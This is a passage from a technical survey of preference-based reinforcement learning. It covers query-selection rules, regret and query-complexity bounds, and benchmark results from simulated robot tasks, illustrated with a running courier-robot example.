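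The Frank–Wolfe algorithm finds the best visit frequencies. At each iteration, it calculates how much an extra visit to each state would improve the design, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy with these values as the reward. It then mixes the new policy's visit frequencies with the old ones. If the reinforcement-learning step is exact, the gap between the current design and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of iterations. Other objectives can replace the determinant. A-optimal design minimises the total squared error of the weights, and V-optimal design minimises the error of the predictions the designer cares about.

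The objective makes two approximations. First, it gives each of the K options the same chance of being chosen, because the true chances depend on the unknown weights. It therefore overrates questions with obvious answers, as the plain determinant does, though an adaptive version can substitute estimated chances after each batch. Second, it overstates the value of random policies. If two policies each flip a coin between the same two states, they land in the same state half the time, and the comparison is then uninformative. Yet they get the same score as two policies that always land in different states. The exact information is never less than (K − 1)/K of the formula's value, so the error is at most a factor of two for pairs and smaller for larger K.

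The method also requires more answers from the evaluator, because the theory assumes a separate choice at each of the H steps of an episode, or TH choices for T episodes. In practice, people would compare trajectories cut off at each step. Schacht and colleagues prove that if features add up along a trajectory, these comparisons provide at least a quarter of the information that the approximate objective assigns to comparing single states.

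Schacht and colleagues tested ED-PBRL on learning a user's taste in images. Each trajectory was a prompt of six design terms for an image generator. With simulated users whose true weights were known, the method recovered the weights from fewer questions than random exploration. In a second test, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received a style description, such as "noir" or "watercolor", and repeatedly picked the best match from four images. With the strongest regularisation tried, the learned reward predicted about 60% of new choices after either 10 or 50 episodes, compared with 25% for guessing. Random exploration was less accurate with fewer episodes. Adding a term always changes the prompt in the same, known way, so this application fully satisfies the assumption of known transitions. A courier robot, by contrast, would first have to learn how traffic behaves, and errors in its traffic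 model would carry over into the design.

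## How many comparisons are needed

Choosing pairs well reduces the number of questions, but only to a limit that depends mainly on how much value the agent is allowed to lose while it learns.

### Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

Wu and Sun's *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* controls this trade-off with the threshold introduced earlier, ε. The algorithm asks about a pair only if two independent draws of the reward weights, θ₀ and θ₁, are expected to disagree enough about its return difference:

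E |⟨θ₀ − θ₁, x⟩| > ε

The threshold determines both the regret and the number of questions. When the algorithm skips a question, plausible rewards differ by at most about ε on that pair, so skipping adds about ε to the regret, or about εT over T rounds. If the draws have covariance σ²V⁻¹, every question the algorithm asks has a V⁻¹ norm of at least about ε/σ. The squared norms of all the questions sum to at most about d log T, as in the regret proof for Randomised Preference Optimisation (RPO), so the algorithm asks at most about σ²d log T/ε² questions.

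With ε = T^(−β) and β between 0 and ½, regret grows like T^(1−β) and the number of queries like T^(2β). For T = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| β | Threshold ε | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 0.046 | 464 | 464 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

Reaching an average loss of ε per round takes 1/ε² queries, so halving the average loss takes four times as many. An average loss of 0.1 takes about 100 queries, whether the robot runs for 10,000 rounds or a million.

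These figures describe growth rates and are no guide to an actual budget. The full regret bound is of order

εT√d + γd³H^(5/2)√T + γ³d^(17/2)H^(11/2), with γ = √(κ + B²)

where B limits the length of the weight vector. The theorem assumes a linear MDP, in which the same d features must predict both rewards and transitions. The courier's two features say nothing about where a turn leads, so its town needs one feature for each of the 400 combinations of corner and direction. With d = 400 and H = 20, the last term exceeds 10²⁹ even if γ is only 1. Since the two policies together can lose at most 40 per round, the bound is uninformative for the first 10²⁷ rounds.

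The theorem's query bound, d⁴γ⁴/ε², also looks loose. In the algorithm, σ is of order γ√d, so the counting argument above gives d²γ²/ε². Wu and Sun acknowledge that their dependence on d and H may be improvable.

Their version for non-linear rewards draws rewards and dynamics from a Bayesian posterior. It has the same trade-off in T, but only on average over the prior.

### Why asking less must cost regret

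No algorithm can improve on these exponents. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that any algorithm whose regret is at most of order T^(1−β) on every problem needs at least on the order of T^(2β) queries on some problem.

The proof starts with a bandit that pays 0 or 1, where the learner sees a payoff only if it asks. Suppose one option is worse than the best by Δ on average. In a second version of the problem, its average payoff is higher by 2Δ, which makes it the best by Δ. Each observed payoff of this option gives only about Δ² of information about which version is real, so the learner needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell them apart. With far fewer, it will choose wrongly in at least half the rounds of one version and lose about TΔ/2. If Δ is a large enough multiple of T^(−β), that loss would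 exceed the regret guarantee. The learner must therefore make on the order of 1/Δ², or T^(2β), observations.

To extend this to comparisons, Sekhari and colleagues have the bandit learner play two options and pick the one with the higher payoff as the winner, tossing a coin if they tie. The first option then wins with probability (z + 1)/2, where z is the difference in average payoff. If an algorithm could learn from fewer comparisons than the theorem allows, the bandit learner could use it to beat the bandit limit. A bandit is a one-state MDP, so the limit also applies to reinforcement learning. The constant in the proof is about one ten-thousandth, so although the theorem limits how slowly the number of queries can grow, it hardly restricts a robot that runs for 10,000 rounds.

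### When the best option is clearly better

The problems in this proof get harder as T grows, because the gap Δ between the options shrinks. If the gap stays fixed, the learner can eventually stop asking for comparisons.

Sekhari and colleagues show this for contextual bandits, where the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and moves on to an unrelated situation. Their algorithm keeps every preference function that fits the answers so far and lists the actions that are best under at least one of them. If the list has one action, the algorithm takes it without asking. If it has several, the remaining functions must still differ by at least Δ on some pair of actions, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the answers rule out such differences.

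Let Δ be the smallest advantage of the best action over the second best in any situation, and let d be the eluder dimension of the preference functions, which is about the number of features if they are linear. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the guarantees are

regret at most min{√T, d/Δ}, queries at most min{T, d²/Δ²}

The algorithm does not need to know Δ. If d = 2 and the best turn at every junction is better than the next by at least 0.1, these formulas allow 400 queries and a regret of 20, however long the courier drives. If Δ is 0.01, d²/Δ² rises to 40,000, so a courier that makes 10,000 decisions may have to ask about all of them. The full query bound also contains the cube of the number of actions. With four directions, this factor of 64 raises the 400 queries to 25,600, so the algorithm is guaranteed to save queries only after about that many decisions.

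A few near-ties don't add many queries. If only 10 of the courier's decisions have a gap below 0.1, they add about 10² = 100 queries to the 400.

The same paper extends the method to MDPs by running a separate copy for each step of the episode. The evaluator must compare two actions in the current state, judging each by how well the evaluator's own policy would do afterwards, so the guarantee does not cover comparisons of whole trajectories.

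### The main guarantees

Guarantees for trajectory comparisons rest on different assumptions about rewards and dynamics. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) gives a regret bound that depends on the eluder dimensions of the possible dynamics and preferences but not on the number of states. In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (ICML 2026), Mao, Fan and colleagues prove regret of order √T for broad classes of functions. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao study smooth rewards and dynamics that need no finite list of features.

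The table omits constants, logarithms, powers of the episode length H, and bounds on the weights. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. d is the number of features, except for Wang and colleagues, where it is the eluder dimension of the reward class.

| Source | Setting and assumptions | Tractable? | Regret or suboptimality | Queries | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Finite states; the better policy wins by a margin | Yes | Suboptimality ε | Finite bound | Finite bound, counted separately |
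| *Dueling RL* | Finite states; returns linear in features | No | Regret κd√T, plus the cost of learning the dynamics | T | T pairs of episodes |
| *Human-in-the-loop* | Linear dynamics and a straight preference curve | No | Regret d√T | T | T pairs |
| Wang and colleagues (interface) | An RL algorithm that tolerates reward errors up to g(ε) | If that algorithm is | Suboptimality ε | κ²d²/g(ε)² | The same as with true rewards |
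| Zhan and colleagues (REGIME) | Linear reward; dynamics learnable without rewards | No | Suboptimality ε | κ²d²/ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs if states are finite |
| Wu and Sun | Linear MDP | Yes | Regret T^(1−β), at best d³√(κT) | T^(2β) | T pairs |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Linear reward; an RL oracle | Given the oracle | Regret √(κd³T) | At most T | T pairs, plus the oracle's episodes |
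| Mao and colleagues | General function classes; bound shown for linear MDPs | Efficient in samples | Regret κd√T | At most T | T rounds |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Smooth rewards and dynamics | Yes | Regret κTᵃ, with a between ½ and 1 | T | T pairs |

Throughout the table, κ is the largest inverse slope of the preference curve. Mao and colleagues write the factor as 1/κ, presumably because their κ is the smallest slope. Zhan and colleagues define κ as the table does. If r_max is the largest possible return, their definition gives exp(r_max), but their printed formula has exp(2r_max). For r_max = 10, exp(r_max) is about 22,000 and exp(2r_max) is about 485 million.

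### Answers and episodes

In *Dueling RL*, the evaluator compares every pair of trajectories the algorithm records, including those used to learn the dynamics. Zhan and colleagues calculate that the algorithm needs on the order of (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs, and as many comparisons, to reach suboptimality ε. REGIME needs the same number of pairs but only κ²d²/ε² comparisons, because it learns the dynamics without the evaluator.

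How much this saves depends on κ. The courier's town has 100 corners, four directions and two reward features, so S²Ad is 80,000. If returns differed by at most 1, κ would be about 5 and κ²d² would be about 100. For ε = 0.1, REGIME's bound would then be about 10,000 answers, compared with about 8 million for *Dueling RL*. S²Ad and κ²d² are equal when κ is about 141, which corresponds to returns that differ by at most about 5. The courier's actual κ is 163,000, which makes κ²d² about 10¹¹, so learning the dynamics adds almost nothing to either bound.

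In linear MDPs, the number of comparisons in REGIME's guarantee still grows like d², but the number of episodes grows like d⁶ when the goal is to match the best policy of any kind. A fast simulator could run those episodes without adding to the evaluator's work.

### What dimension, horizon and κ cost

To compare regret bounds with suboptimality bounds, one can compute how many rounds it takes to bring the average loss down to ε. A regret of c√T after T rounds gives an average loss of c/√T, which falls to ε after c²/ε² rounds.

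By this measure, dimension contributes a factor of d² for *Dueling RL*, d³ for RPO and d⁶ for Wu and Sun's algorithm. If the courier had to learn 400 separate rewards, these factors would be 160,000, 64 million and 4 × 10¹⁵. RPO has one more factor of d than the intractable *Dueling RL* because RPO's random draws spread more widely than the confidence ellipsoid. In return, RPO needs only an ordinary RL oracle. Wu and Sun's factor is larger than RPO's partly because their bound also covers learning the dynamics, which RPO leaves to its oracle.

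We can think of κ as the variance of measurement noise. If an instrument measured the return difference ⟨θ, x⟩ with noise of variance v, each reading would provide x xᵀ/v of information. An answer provides σ′x xᵀ, so it is as informative as a reading with noise variance 1/σ′. For a tied pair such as C and D, that variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. For B and G, the standard deviation is about 400, although the difference being measured is only 12.

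With noisy numerical rewards, regret in linear problems grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise, so comparisons should add a factor of √κ. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues obtain this factor in their regret bound, while *Dueling RL* has a factor of κ. The number of rounds needed therefore grows with κ in the first case and κ² in the second. For the courier's two features, κd³ is about 1.3 million and κ²d² is about 10¹¹, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' tractable algorithm has the better bound despite its extra factor of d. *Human-in-the-loop* has no κ in its bound because it assumes a straight preference curve.

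The bounds depend on the horizon H both directly and through κ, which grows exponentially with H. The bound on the number of answers REGIME needs contains H⁵. Wu and Sun's regret bound contains H^(5/2), which also becomes H⁵ when converted into a number of rounds. The growth of κ matters far more, since doubling an episode from 10 steps to 20 multiplies H⁵ by 32 and κ by about 22,000. Shorter clips reduce both factors, provided the evaluator can judge them fairly out of context.

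### Can the exponential cost be avoided?

The agent often does not need to measure large differences. The courier needs only one or two answers to learn that B is better than G, because the evaluator almost never gets that comparison wrong. κ appears in the bounds because the proofs treat every answer as if it came from the flattest part of the curve.

In a bandit with finitely many options, the learner can compare every pair on the order of 1/ε² times, up to a logarithmic factor, and pick an option that no other clearly beats. An option that is worse than the best by more than ε loses noticeably more than half its comparisons with the best. A larger difference makes the losses more obvious, so the number of comparisons needed does not grow with the range of returns. The same argument works in an MDP with deterministic transitions, where each deterministic policy produces a single trajectory,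 although there may be far too many trajectories to compare them all.

With random transitions, the agent may need to know the size of a large return difference, which it can sometimes measure in small steps. Suppose the courier wants the return difference between B and G with a standard error of 0.5 and treats each run's return as a separate unknown. Comparing B with G directly would take about 650,000 answers. The courier could instead compare G with a run that has four near-misses, that run with one that has three, and so on down to D, and then compare D with B. The returns in each of these six comparisons differ by 2, where the curve is still fairly steep. About 230 answers per comparison, or 1,400 in total, give the same accuracy. With steps of a fixed size, the total grows with the square of the return difference instead of exponentially.

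If no intermediate runs exist, the exponential number of comparisons can be unavoidable. Suppose the courier can produce only A, D and G, and must choose between staying in the depot and the reckless policy, which produces A nine times in ten and G otherwise. If G is worth −10, the depot is the better choice, but if G is worth −8, the reckless policy is worth 0.1 and is better. An evaluator comparing D with G would mistakenly choose G once in about 22,000 answers in the first case and once in about 3,000 in the second. Comparing A with G would be even less informative. The courier would therefore need thousands of answers to make the right choice. If G were 20 below D but correspondingly rarer, the courier would need hundreds of millions.

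Comparing single actions, as in Zhan and colleagues' variant of REGIME, also lowers κ, but κ can still be large if one wrong action can be disastrous.

### Guarantees beyond linear rewards

Mao and colleagues' bound depends on a new measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension (DEED), which is designed to capture the difficulty of learning from feedback that is relative and concerns whole trajectories. Their algorithm, Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning, has regret of order √T whenever the function class has a bounded DEED. The framework also recovers the best known bounds for dueling bandits and for learning from numerical returns.

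In linear MDPs, DEED is at most of order dH, and the regret bound is

dH√T × max(H^(3/2), κ)

The formula uses the larger of H^(3/2) and κ, not their product. Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of up to 1 per step, κ is always larger. At H = 10, κ is 22,000 and H^(3/2) is 32. Using the larger value instead of the product avoids an extra factor of H^(3/2), but the result still grows exponentially with the horizon.

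Pavlovic and colleagues drop the finite list of features. They assume that a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state–action pairs are, describes how smoothly rewards and transitions vary. This is like having infinitely many features whose importance gradually fades. If the j-th eigenvalue of the kernel falls like j^(−p), the regret grows like Tᵃ, with

a = 1 − (p − 1)²/(2p(p + 1))

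For the popular Matérn kernels, p = 1 + 2ν/n, where ν measures smoothness and n is the number of inputs that describe a state and action. With ν = 5/2 and two inputs, a is about 0.80. Ignoring constants, κ and H, reaching an average loss of 0.1 then takes about 110,000 rounds, whereas it would take 100 if regret grew like √T. With four inputs, it takes about 2 billion rounds. The algorithm asks one question per round, so it needs as many answers as rounds.

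The algorithm, PROSTO, explores by adding a random function to its reward estimate, much as RPO adds noise to its weights. The best known method for numerical rewards divides the space of states and actions into small regions and learns in each separately. PROSTO cannot do this, because its feedback covers a whole trajectory and random transitions make it impossible to know in advance which regions the trajectory will pass through. However, PROSTO runs in polynomial time, and nobody has shown that the method for numerical rewards does. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether their regret bound is the best possible.

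### Are comparisons harder to learn from than rewards?

Mao and colleagues conclude from their √T bound that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. This is true of how regret grows with T, but each comparison gives the agent less information than numerical rewards would. It doesn't reveal the reward at each step, and the agent can only infer how much better one trajectory is from how often the evaluator chooses it over the other.

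Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the second loss by studying an agent that sees a numerical reward only at the end of each episode. Their bound depends on the coverability of the MDP. This is the smallest C for which each step has a single distribution over state–action pairs such that no policy visits any pair with more than C times the probability the distribution gives it. In the courier's town, coverability is at most 400, because a uniform distribution gives each of the 400 state–action pairs a probability of 1/400.

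Their algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy after about CdH³/ε² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the function classes. That is only about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs when it sees every step's reward. They prove a bound of the same order for comparisons. However, they scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and leave out a constant that depends on how sharply the evaluator distinguishes between returns, so the bound doesn't show how many more comparisons a flat preference curve requires.

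The algorithm finds out which steps matter by following its new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, repeating this for every h. When the feedback is comparisons, the evaluator compares each of these runs with a run of the reference policy alone. The algorithm must also fit the reward and the value function together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and then exploring optimistically with it can trap the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct its mistake.

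When coverability is large, seeing only total rewards can greatly increase the number of episodes an agent needs. Chen and colleagues construct two-step MDPs with known transitions in which an agent that sees each step's reward needs about d²/ε² episodes, while one that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent picks a direction in d-dimensional space, and z is the cosine of the angle between that direction and a hidden one. The reward for the first step is z if z is at most ½, and 2z − ½ otherwise. The reward for the second step is −z. From either reward alone, the agent could work out how close it is to the hidden direction. But the total is zero whenever z is at most ½, so the agent learns almost nothing until it picks a direction within 60 degrees of the hidden one. A third of all directions are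 that close in two dimensions, but only about one in 20 million is in 100 dimensions.

Comparisons don't help, because any two runs outside this small region have the same return, so the evaluator picks between them at random. The problem is hard because the non-linear rewards cancel each other when added up. If each step's reward is linear in known features, as it is for the courier, the return is linear too, and any difference in features that affects the return also affects the evaluator's answers.

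## What query selection gains in simulated control tasks

The guarantees for learning from trajectory comparisons do not show how many answers a deep neural reward model needs in practice. Researchers have measured this mainly on simulated robots and video games that already have a numerical reward, which they hide from the agent. A program acts as the evaluator, picking whichever of two short clips has the higher total hidden reward. Researchers also use the hidden reward to measure how well the trained agent performs. Because the program answers instantly, they can train many agents on the same number of answers while varying the rule for choosing questions.

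### Disagreement against random questions

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used clips of one to two seconds and an ensemble of three reward networks. To choose queries, their algorithm drew ten times as many random pairs of clips as it could use and kept the pairs on which the three networks' predictions varied most.

Christiano and colleagues tested choosing queries by disagreement against choosing them at random. They gave each version 700 answers on the simulated robots and averaged five runs, then gave each 5,500 answers on the Atari games and averaged three. In some tasks, the agent performed worse when queries were chosen by disagreement than when they were chosen at random. They called disagreement a crude approximation and suggested that future algorithms should estimate how much an answer would improve the agent.

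Two other changes had clearer effects. When the algorithm asked all its questions at the start of training, the reward networks learned only part of the reward, because the early clips did not show what the agent would do later. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same volley went on forever. Comparing single frames instead of clips also hurt performance, and on the robot tasks, matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more answers.

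### PEBBLE and B-Pref

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced the algorithm that most later experiments build on. Before its first query, a PEBBLE agent practises without a reward model, earning a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Its first clips therefore show more varied and coherent behaviour than random movements would. The agent then learns off-policy, reusing experience from its earlier policies. Whenever the reward model changes, the algorithm recalculates the rewards of all stored experience.

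Lee and colleagues compared uniform random selection with two rules based on uncertainty, one using disagreement within the ensemble and the other using the entropy of the predicted answer. Over ten runs on Quadruped, a four-legged walking robot, both rules beat uniform selection. On the simpler Walker and Cheetah robots, neither improved on uniform selection. In a separate test on Quadruped with 1,400 answers, recalculating old rewards improved performance significantly, and practising before the first question improved it further. This early practice also helped the older on-policy algorithm on Quadruped and Walker, so its benefit does not depend on PEBBLE's other parts.

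Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) published that period's most detailed comparison of selection rules in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning. They ran PEBBLE on Quadruped with 1,000 and 2,000 questions, ten times for each rule. They tested uniform selection, disagreement, entropy and a coverage rule, which spreads the questions out so that no candidate pair is far from a chosen one. They also tested hybrids that shortlist uncertain pairs and then apply the coverage rule to the shortlist.

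Disagreement and entropy gave the best results. Coverage was no better than uniform selection and took longer to compute. It measures distance between the raw states in the clips, so it can treat two pairs as very different even when the difference has nothing to do with the reward. Scheduling more of the questions early or late in training brought no large gain in most tasks.

### Simulated mistakes

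B-Pref also includes imperfect evaluators. One samples its answers from the Bradley–Terry model, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others skip pairs in which neither clip is good, call close pairs equal, or give more weight to the end of a clip. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and the older on-policy algorithm often performed poorly when the evaluator could give wrong answers. Both algorithms chose their questions by disagreement in this test, so selecting uncertain pairs did not protect them from errors.

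When the evaluator could call two clips equal, the uncertainty-based rules received more ties than the other rules but still produced better agents. On hard tasks such as Quadruped, letting the evaluator declare ties or skip questions was more useful than requiring a perfect answer to every question.

The best question can also change when the evaluator never errs, as the courier example shows. As before, a delivery is worth 1 and the weight of a near-miss is equally likely to be −3, −2, −1, 0 or +1. The table compares the information in one answer from a Bradley–Terry evaluator and one from an error-free evaluator, who tosses a coin only if the returns are equal.

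| Pair | Entropy of the predicted answer | Information, Bradley–Terry evaluator | Information, error-free evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| C, D | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| B, G | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The entropy rule picks A against B. This is the most informative of the three questions with the error-free evaluator but the least informative with the noisy one, which often errs because the returns are close. Experiments that use error-free programs as evaluators can therefore make entropy selection look better than it would be with people.

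### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a reason why sophisticated selection rules often barely beat random choice. An off-policy agent stores experience from its whole history and usually draws its questions from all of it. The pairs that would most improve the reward model overall may therefore show behaviour that the agent stopped producing long ago, a problem they call query–policy misalignment.

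Suppose the courier's early policies caused four or five near-misses per run, while its current policy produces only runs like A and B. A neural reward model may be very uncertain whether five near-misses are much worse than four. An answer about two such runs would improve the model but might not help the courier choose between A and B. Unlike a reward model that is linear in known features, a neural network may not generalize from one pair of runs to another.

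To illustrate the problem, Hu and colleagues trained an agent to cross a flat square to a goal, using only eight answers about five-step clips. Uniform selection and selection by disagreement usually chose clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned faster with selection among recent clips. They then tested PEBBLE on two Walker tasks and one Cheetah task, changing only the selection rule. The clips chosen by disagreement were unlikely under the current policy, while recent clips were much more likely and led to considerably better agents.

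Their theoretical argument starts with the average reward error ε over the states and actions that the current policy visits. If the agent's estimate of long-term value adds a further error α, the total error in that estimate is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + α

where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.99, the reward error on visited behaviour counts up to 100 times, while errors elsewhere do not appear at all. But this bound is only about evaluating the current policy. To improve, the agent must also judge behaviour that it does not yet produce. A courier that has never found the harbour district will not learn its value by asking about recent downtown runs.

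Hu and colleagues leave that problem to the reinforcement-learning algorithm, whose own exploration supplies new clips to ask about. On their locomotion tasks, drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history made performance worse, as did removing the algorithm's incentive to act randomly. These results support their approach for tasks like running, where the reward rises gradually with speed and the agent can improve in small steps. They are weaker evidence for tasks where the best behaviour is far from anything the agent currently does.

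The clips being compared can also be too recent. Hu and colleagues usually chose clips from the last ten trajectories. Extending this to fifty brought no improvement on one Quadruped task, but reducing it to five did not always help, perhaps because the clips became too similar. Wu and Sun compare the latest policy with an older one because of the same concern.

Misalignment cannot explain every disappointing result. In some of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random, even though they used on-policy algorithms. Such algorithms draw their clips from current behaviour and, as Hu and colleagues note, do not have the misalignment problem.

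### Separating selection from data augmentation

Hu and colleagues' full method, QPA, changes training as well as query selection. It trains the agent on extra recent experience and cuts each pair of labelled clips into 20 pairs of shorter ones to give the reward model more training data. It has only one reward network, so it cannot choose queries by ensemble disagreement and instead picks recent clips at random.

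The table shows average scores from five runs, and its last column is for an agent that receives the true reward. SURF, another extension of PEBBLE, also crops clips, and it treats its own confident predictions on unlabelled pairs as additional answers. PEBBLE and SURF both choose questions by disagreement.

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
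| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |

On the first task, QPA with 60 answers did better than PEBBLE with 150. But SURF with 60 answers also came close to PEBBLE with 150, although SURF and PEBBLE select questions in the same way. SURF gets more training data out of each answer and also uses the model's own predictions, which on this task nearly made up for having 90 fewer answers. The benefit was not reliable, since SURF did worse than PEBBLE on the last three tasks in the table.

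When Hu and colleagues added QPA's parts to PEBBLE one at a time, choosing recent clips helped, but the full method's success depended on combining this with extra training on recent experience. Cutting up the clips helped on most tasks. The gap between PEBBLE and QPA in the table therefore overstates the gain from query selection.

### Recent clips, distinct movements and longer clips

In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested QPA again on six tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. After a million steps, QPA and PEBBLE both succeeded 53% of the time on average. QPA succeeded more often at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but less often at closing a window (26% against 60%). Averaged over the six tasks, using recent clips did not show the advantage it had in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

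SENIOR prioritises clips in which the arm moves a lot, and pairs clips with different directions of movement. It also rewards the agent for visiting states that are common in the labelled clips but rare in its own experience. Adding these changes to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%. Adding them to Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), which trains the reward model partly on how well the agent's value estimates predict preferences, raised it from 54% to 97%. These are among the largest gains in the literature, but the comparison with the original algorithms does not show how much of the gain came from better questions and how much from better exploration.

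Choosing distinct movements is meant to make comparisons easier for people to judge. The experiments do not test this, because a program answers the queries and every pair is equally easy for it. The published formula can also treat two clips as opposites when they move in the same direction, because it measures direction by the main axis of each movement, and an axis can point either way.

*LEMUR* (2026), which deals with several objectives at once, isolates the effect of question choice more cleanly. It compares uniform selection with an entropy rule that chooses from ten times as many candidates, keeping the number of answers and the clip length the same. The entropy rule gave a modest gain, but uniform selection achieved most of the available return without the extra computation. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered significantly more than which clips it showed.

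This agrees with earlier results on clip length. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE learned more from longer clips than from single steps. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped more per question but less per frame. An experiment that counts only questions therefore favours long clips, even though a person needs more time to watch them.

### UBP2: planning what to ask about

The methods above mostly choose among clips that the agent has already recorded. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, also direct the agent towards behaviour that is worth recording. Their method, Uncertainty-Balanced Preference Planning, trains ensembles that predict the reward, the next state and the long-term value. At each step, it imagines many short sequences of actions and scores each one by

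predicted reward and later value + weighted uncertainty about reward, dynamics and value

The agent replans after every action, as in model predictive control, and the plus sign makes the score optimistic. Once the agent has used up its questions, it stops planning and follows a learned policy.

UBP2 also has a rule for choosing pairs from the recorded clips. Each reward network gives a probability that the first clip wins, and the pair's score is the mean of these probabilities plus their standard deviation. This is an odd measure of information. If every network is certain that the first clip wins, the score is 1 + 0 = 1, even though the answer would not help distinguish the networks. If half are certain that the first clip wins and half are certain that the second does, the score is also 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the answer would give a full bit of information about which networks are right.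 The score also depends on the order of the clips, since swapping them in the first case would lower it from 1 to 0.

The experiments covered ten Meta-World tasks, with 5 to 15 runs and, depending on the task, 500 to 10,000 answers. The score is the success rate averaged over a million training steps, so it reflects how fast the agent learns as well as how good its final policy is. UBP2 averaged 76.1. MRN averaged 61.6, and RUNE, which adds reward uncertainty to the agent's reward as an exploration bonus, averaged 60.8.

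The next table shows what happened when Nabail and colleagues switched off parts of the method.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1 |
| No bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5 |
| No bonus for uncertain values | 74.3 |
| No bonus for uncertain dynamics | 69.8 |
| No pair selection | 69.3 |
| No bonuses and no pair selection | 62.6 |

Switching off pair selection lowered UBP2's average score on every task, with a mean loss of about 7 points. More than a third of the total loss came from one task, sweeping an object into a hole, where the score fell from 36.4 to 11.2. The bonus for uncertain dynamics added almost as much as pair selection, while the bonus for uncertain rewards added less than a point. Much of UBP2's success therefore comes from learning how the environment works, which requires no answers from the evaluator.

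On the harder tasks that Nabail and colleagues used to compare selection rules, UBP2's rule beat both disagreement and entropy. With entropy, the agent almost never opened a door. UBP2's rule worked on these tasks despite the weaknesses of its formula, perhaps because it tends to choose clips that already look successful. Preferring good clips may matter more than resolving uncertainty when most recorded behaviour is failure, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

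When the agent had to learn from camera images instead of exact positions, UBP2 did well on Walker, but algorithms that do not plan with a model outperformed it on Cheetah. UBP2's regret bound assumes that the reward model's uncertainty is already well calibrated, so the bound does not show how many comparisons are needed to reach that calibration.

### How far to trust the simulated gains

Results vary so much between runs that five runs are often too few to compare methods reliably. On the Quadruped walking task, QPA averaged 670 and PEBBLE 491, but both had a standard deviation of about 300. If that is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of the difference is about 190, slightly more than the difference. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 45 runs of each method. QPA's overall record is more convincing than this one result, since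 it had the highest average in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues tabulated.

A method's measured success rate can change more when another team repeats the experiment than when the same team adds runs. QPA unlocked the door 80% of the time in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, but 28% of the time in those of Ni and colleagues. These results could both be correct, since the two teams may have used different budgets and settings. A baseline's score in one paper is therefore a poor guide to how well the method works in general.

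Tuning is another reason for caution. Ni and colleagues tried three decay rates for SENIOR's exploration bonus and reported the best results. Nabail and colleagues chose UBP2's planning horizon separately for each task. On the sweeping task, planning 11 steps ahead instead of 7 lowered the score from 36.4 to 15.0, nearly as much as switching off pair selection did. In a simulator, the hidden reward makes it possible to compare settings without extra judgements. With a real evaluator, tuning would take extra judgements that the reported number of answers doesn't include, as in El Hasnaouy and colleagues' experiments.

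The simulated tasks may also make random questions look unusually good. The B-Pref tasks have dense rewards, so almost any two clips differ in total reward and an error-free program can rank them. With sparse rewards, many random pairs would be ties. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Atari games, where two clips often both had a reward of zero. A rule that finds the rare informative pairs could save more answers in such tasks, provided the agent has recorded some of those pairs.

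## When the answers come from people

People take longer and make more mistakes on some pairs of trajectories than on others, and they may not be comparing summed rewards at all. A program that answers from a hidden reward does not have these problems, so a selection rule that works well with one can still choose poor questions for a person.

### Close calls

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, showed people pairs of clips of simulated robots and checked their answers against the robots' built-in reward. The closer the two clips' returns were, the less often people's answers matched the reward. *CLARIFY* (2025) found the same pattern, and its participants also gave a clear preference more often when the returns were further apart.

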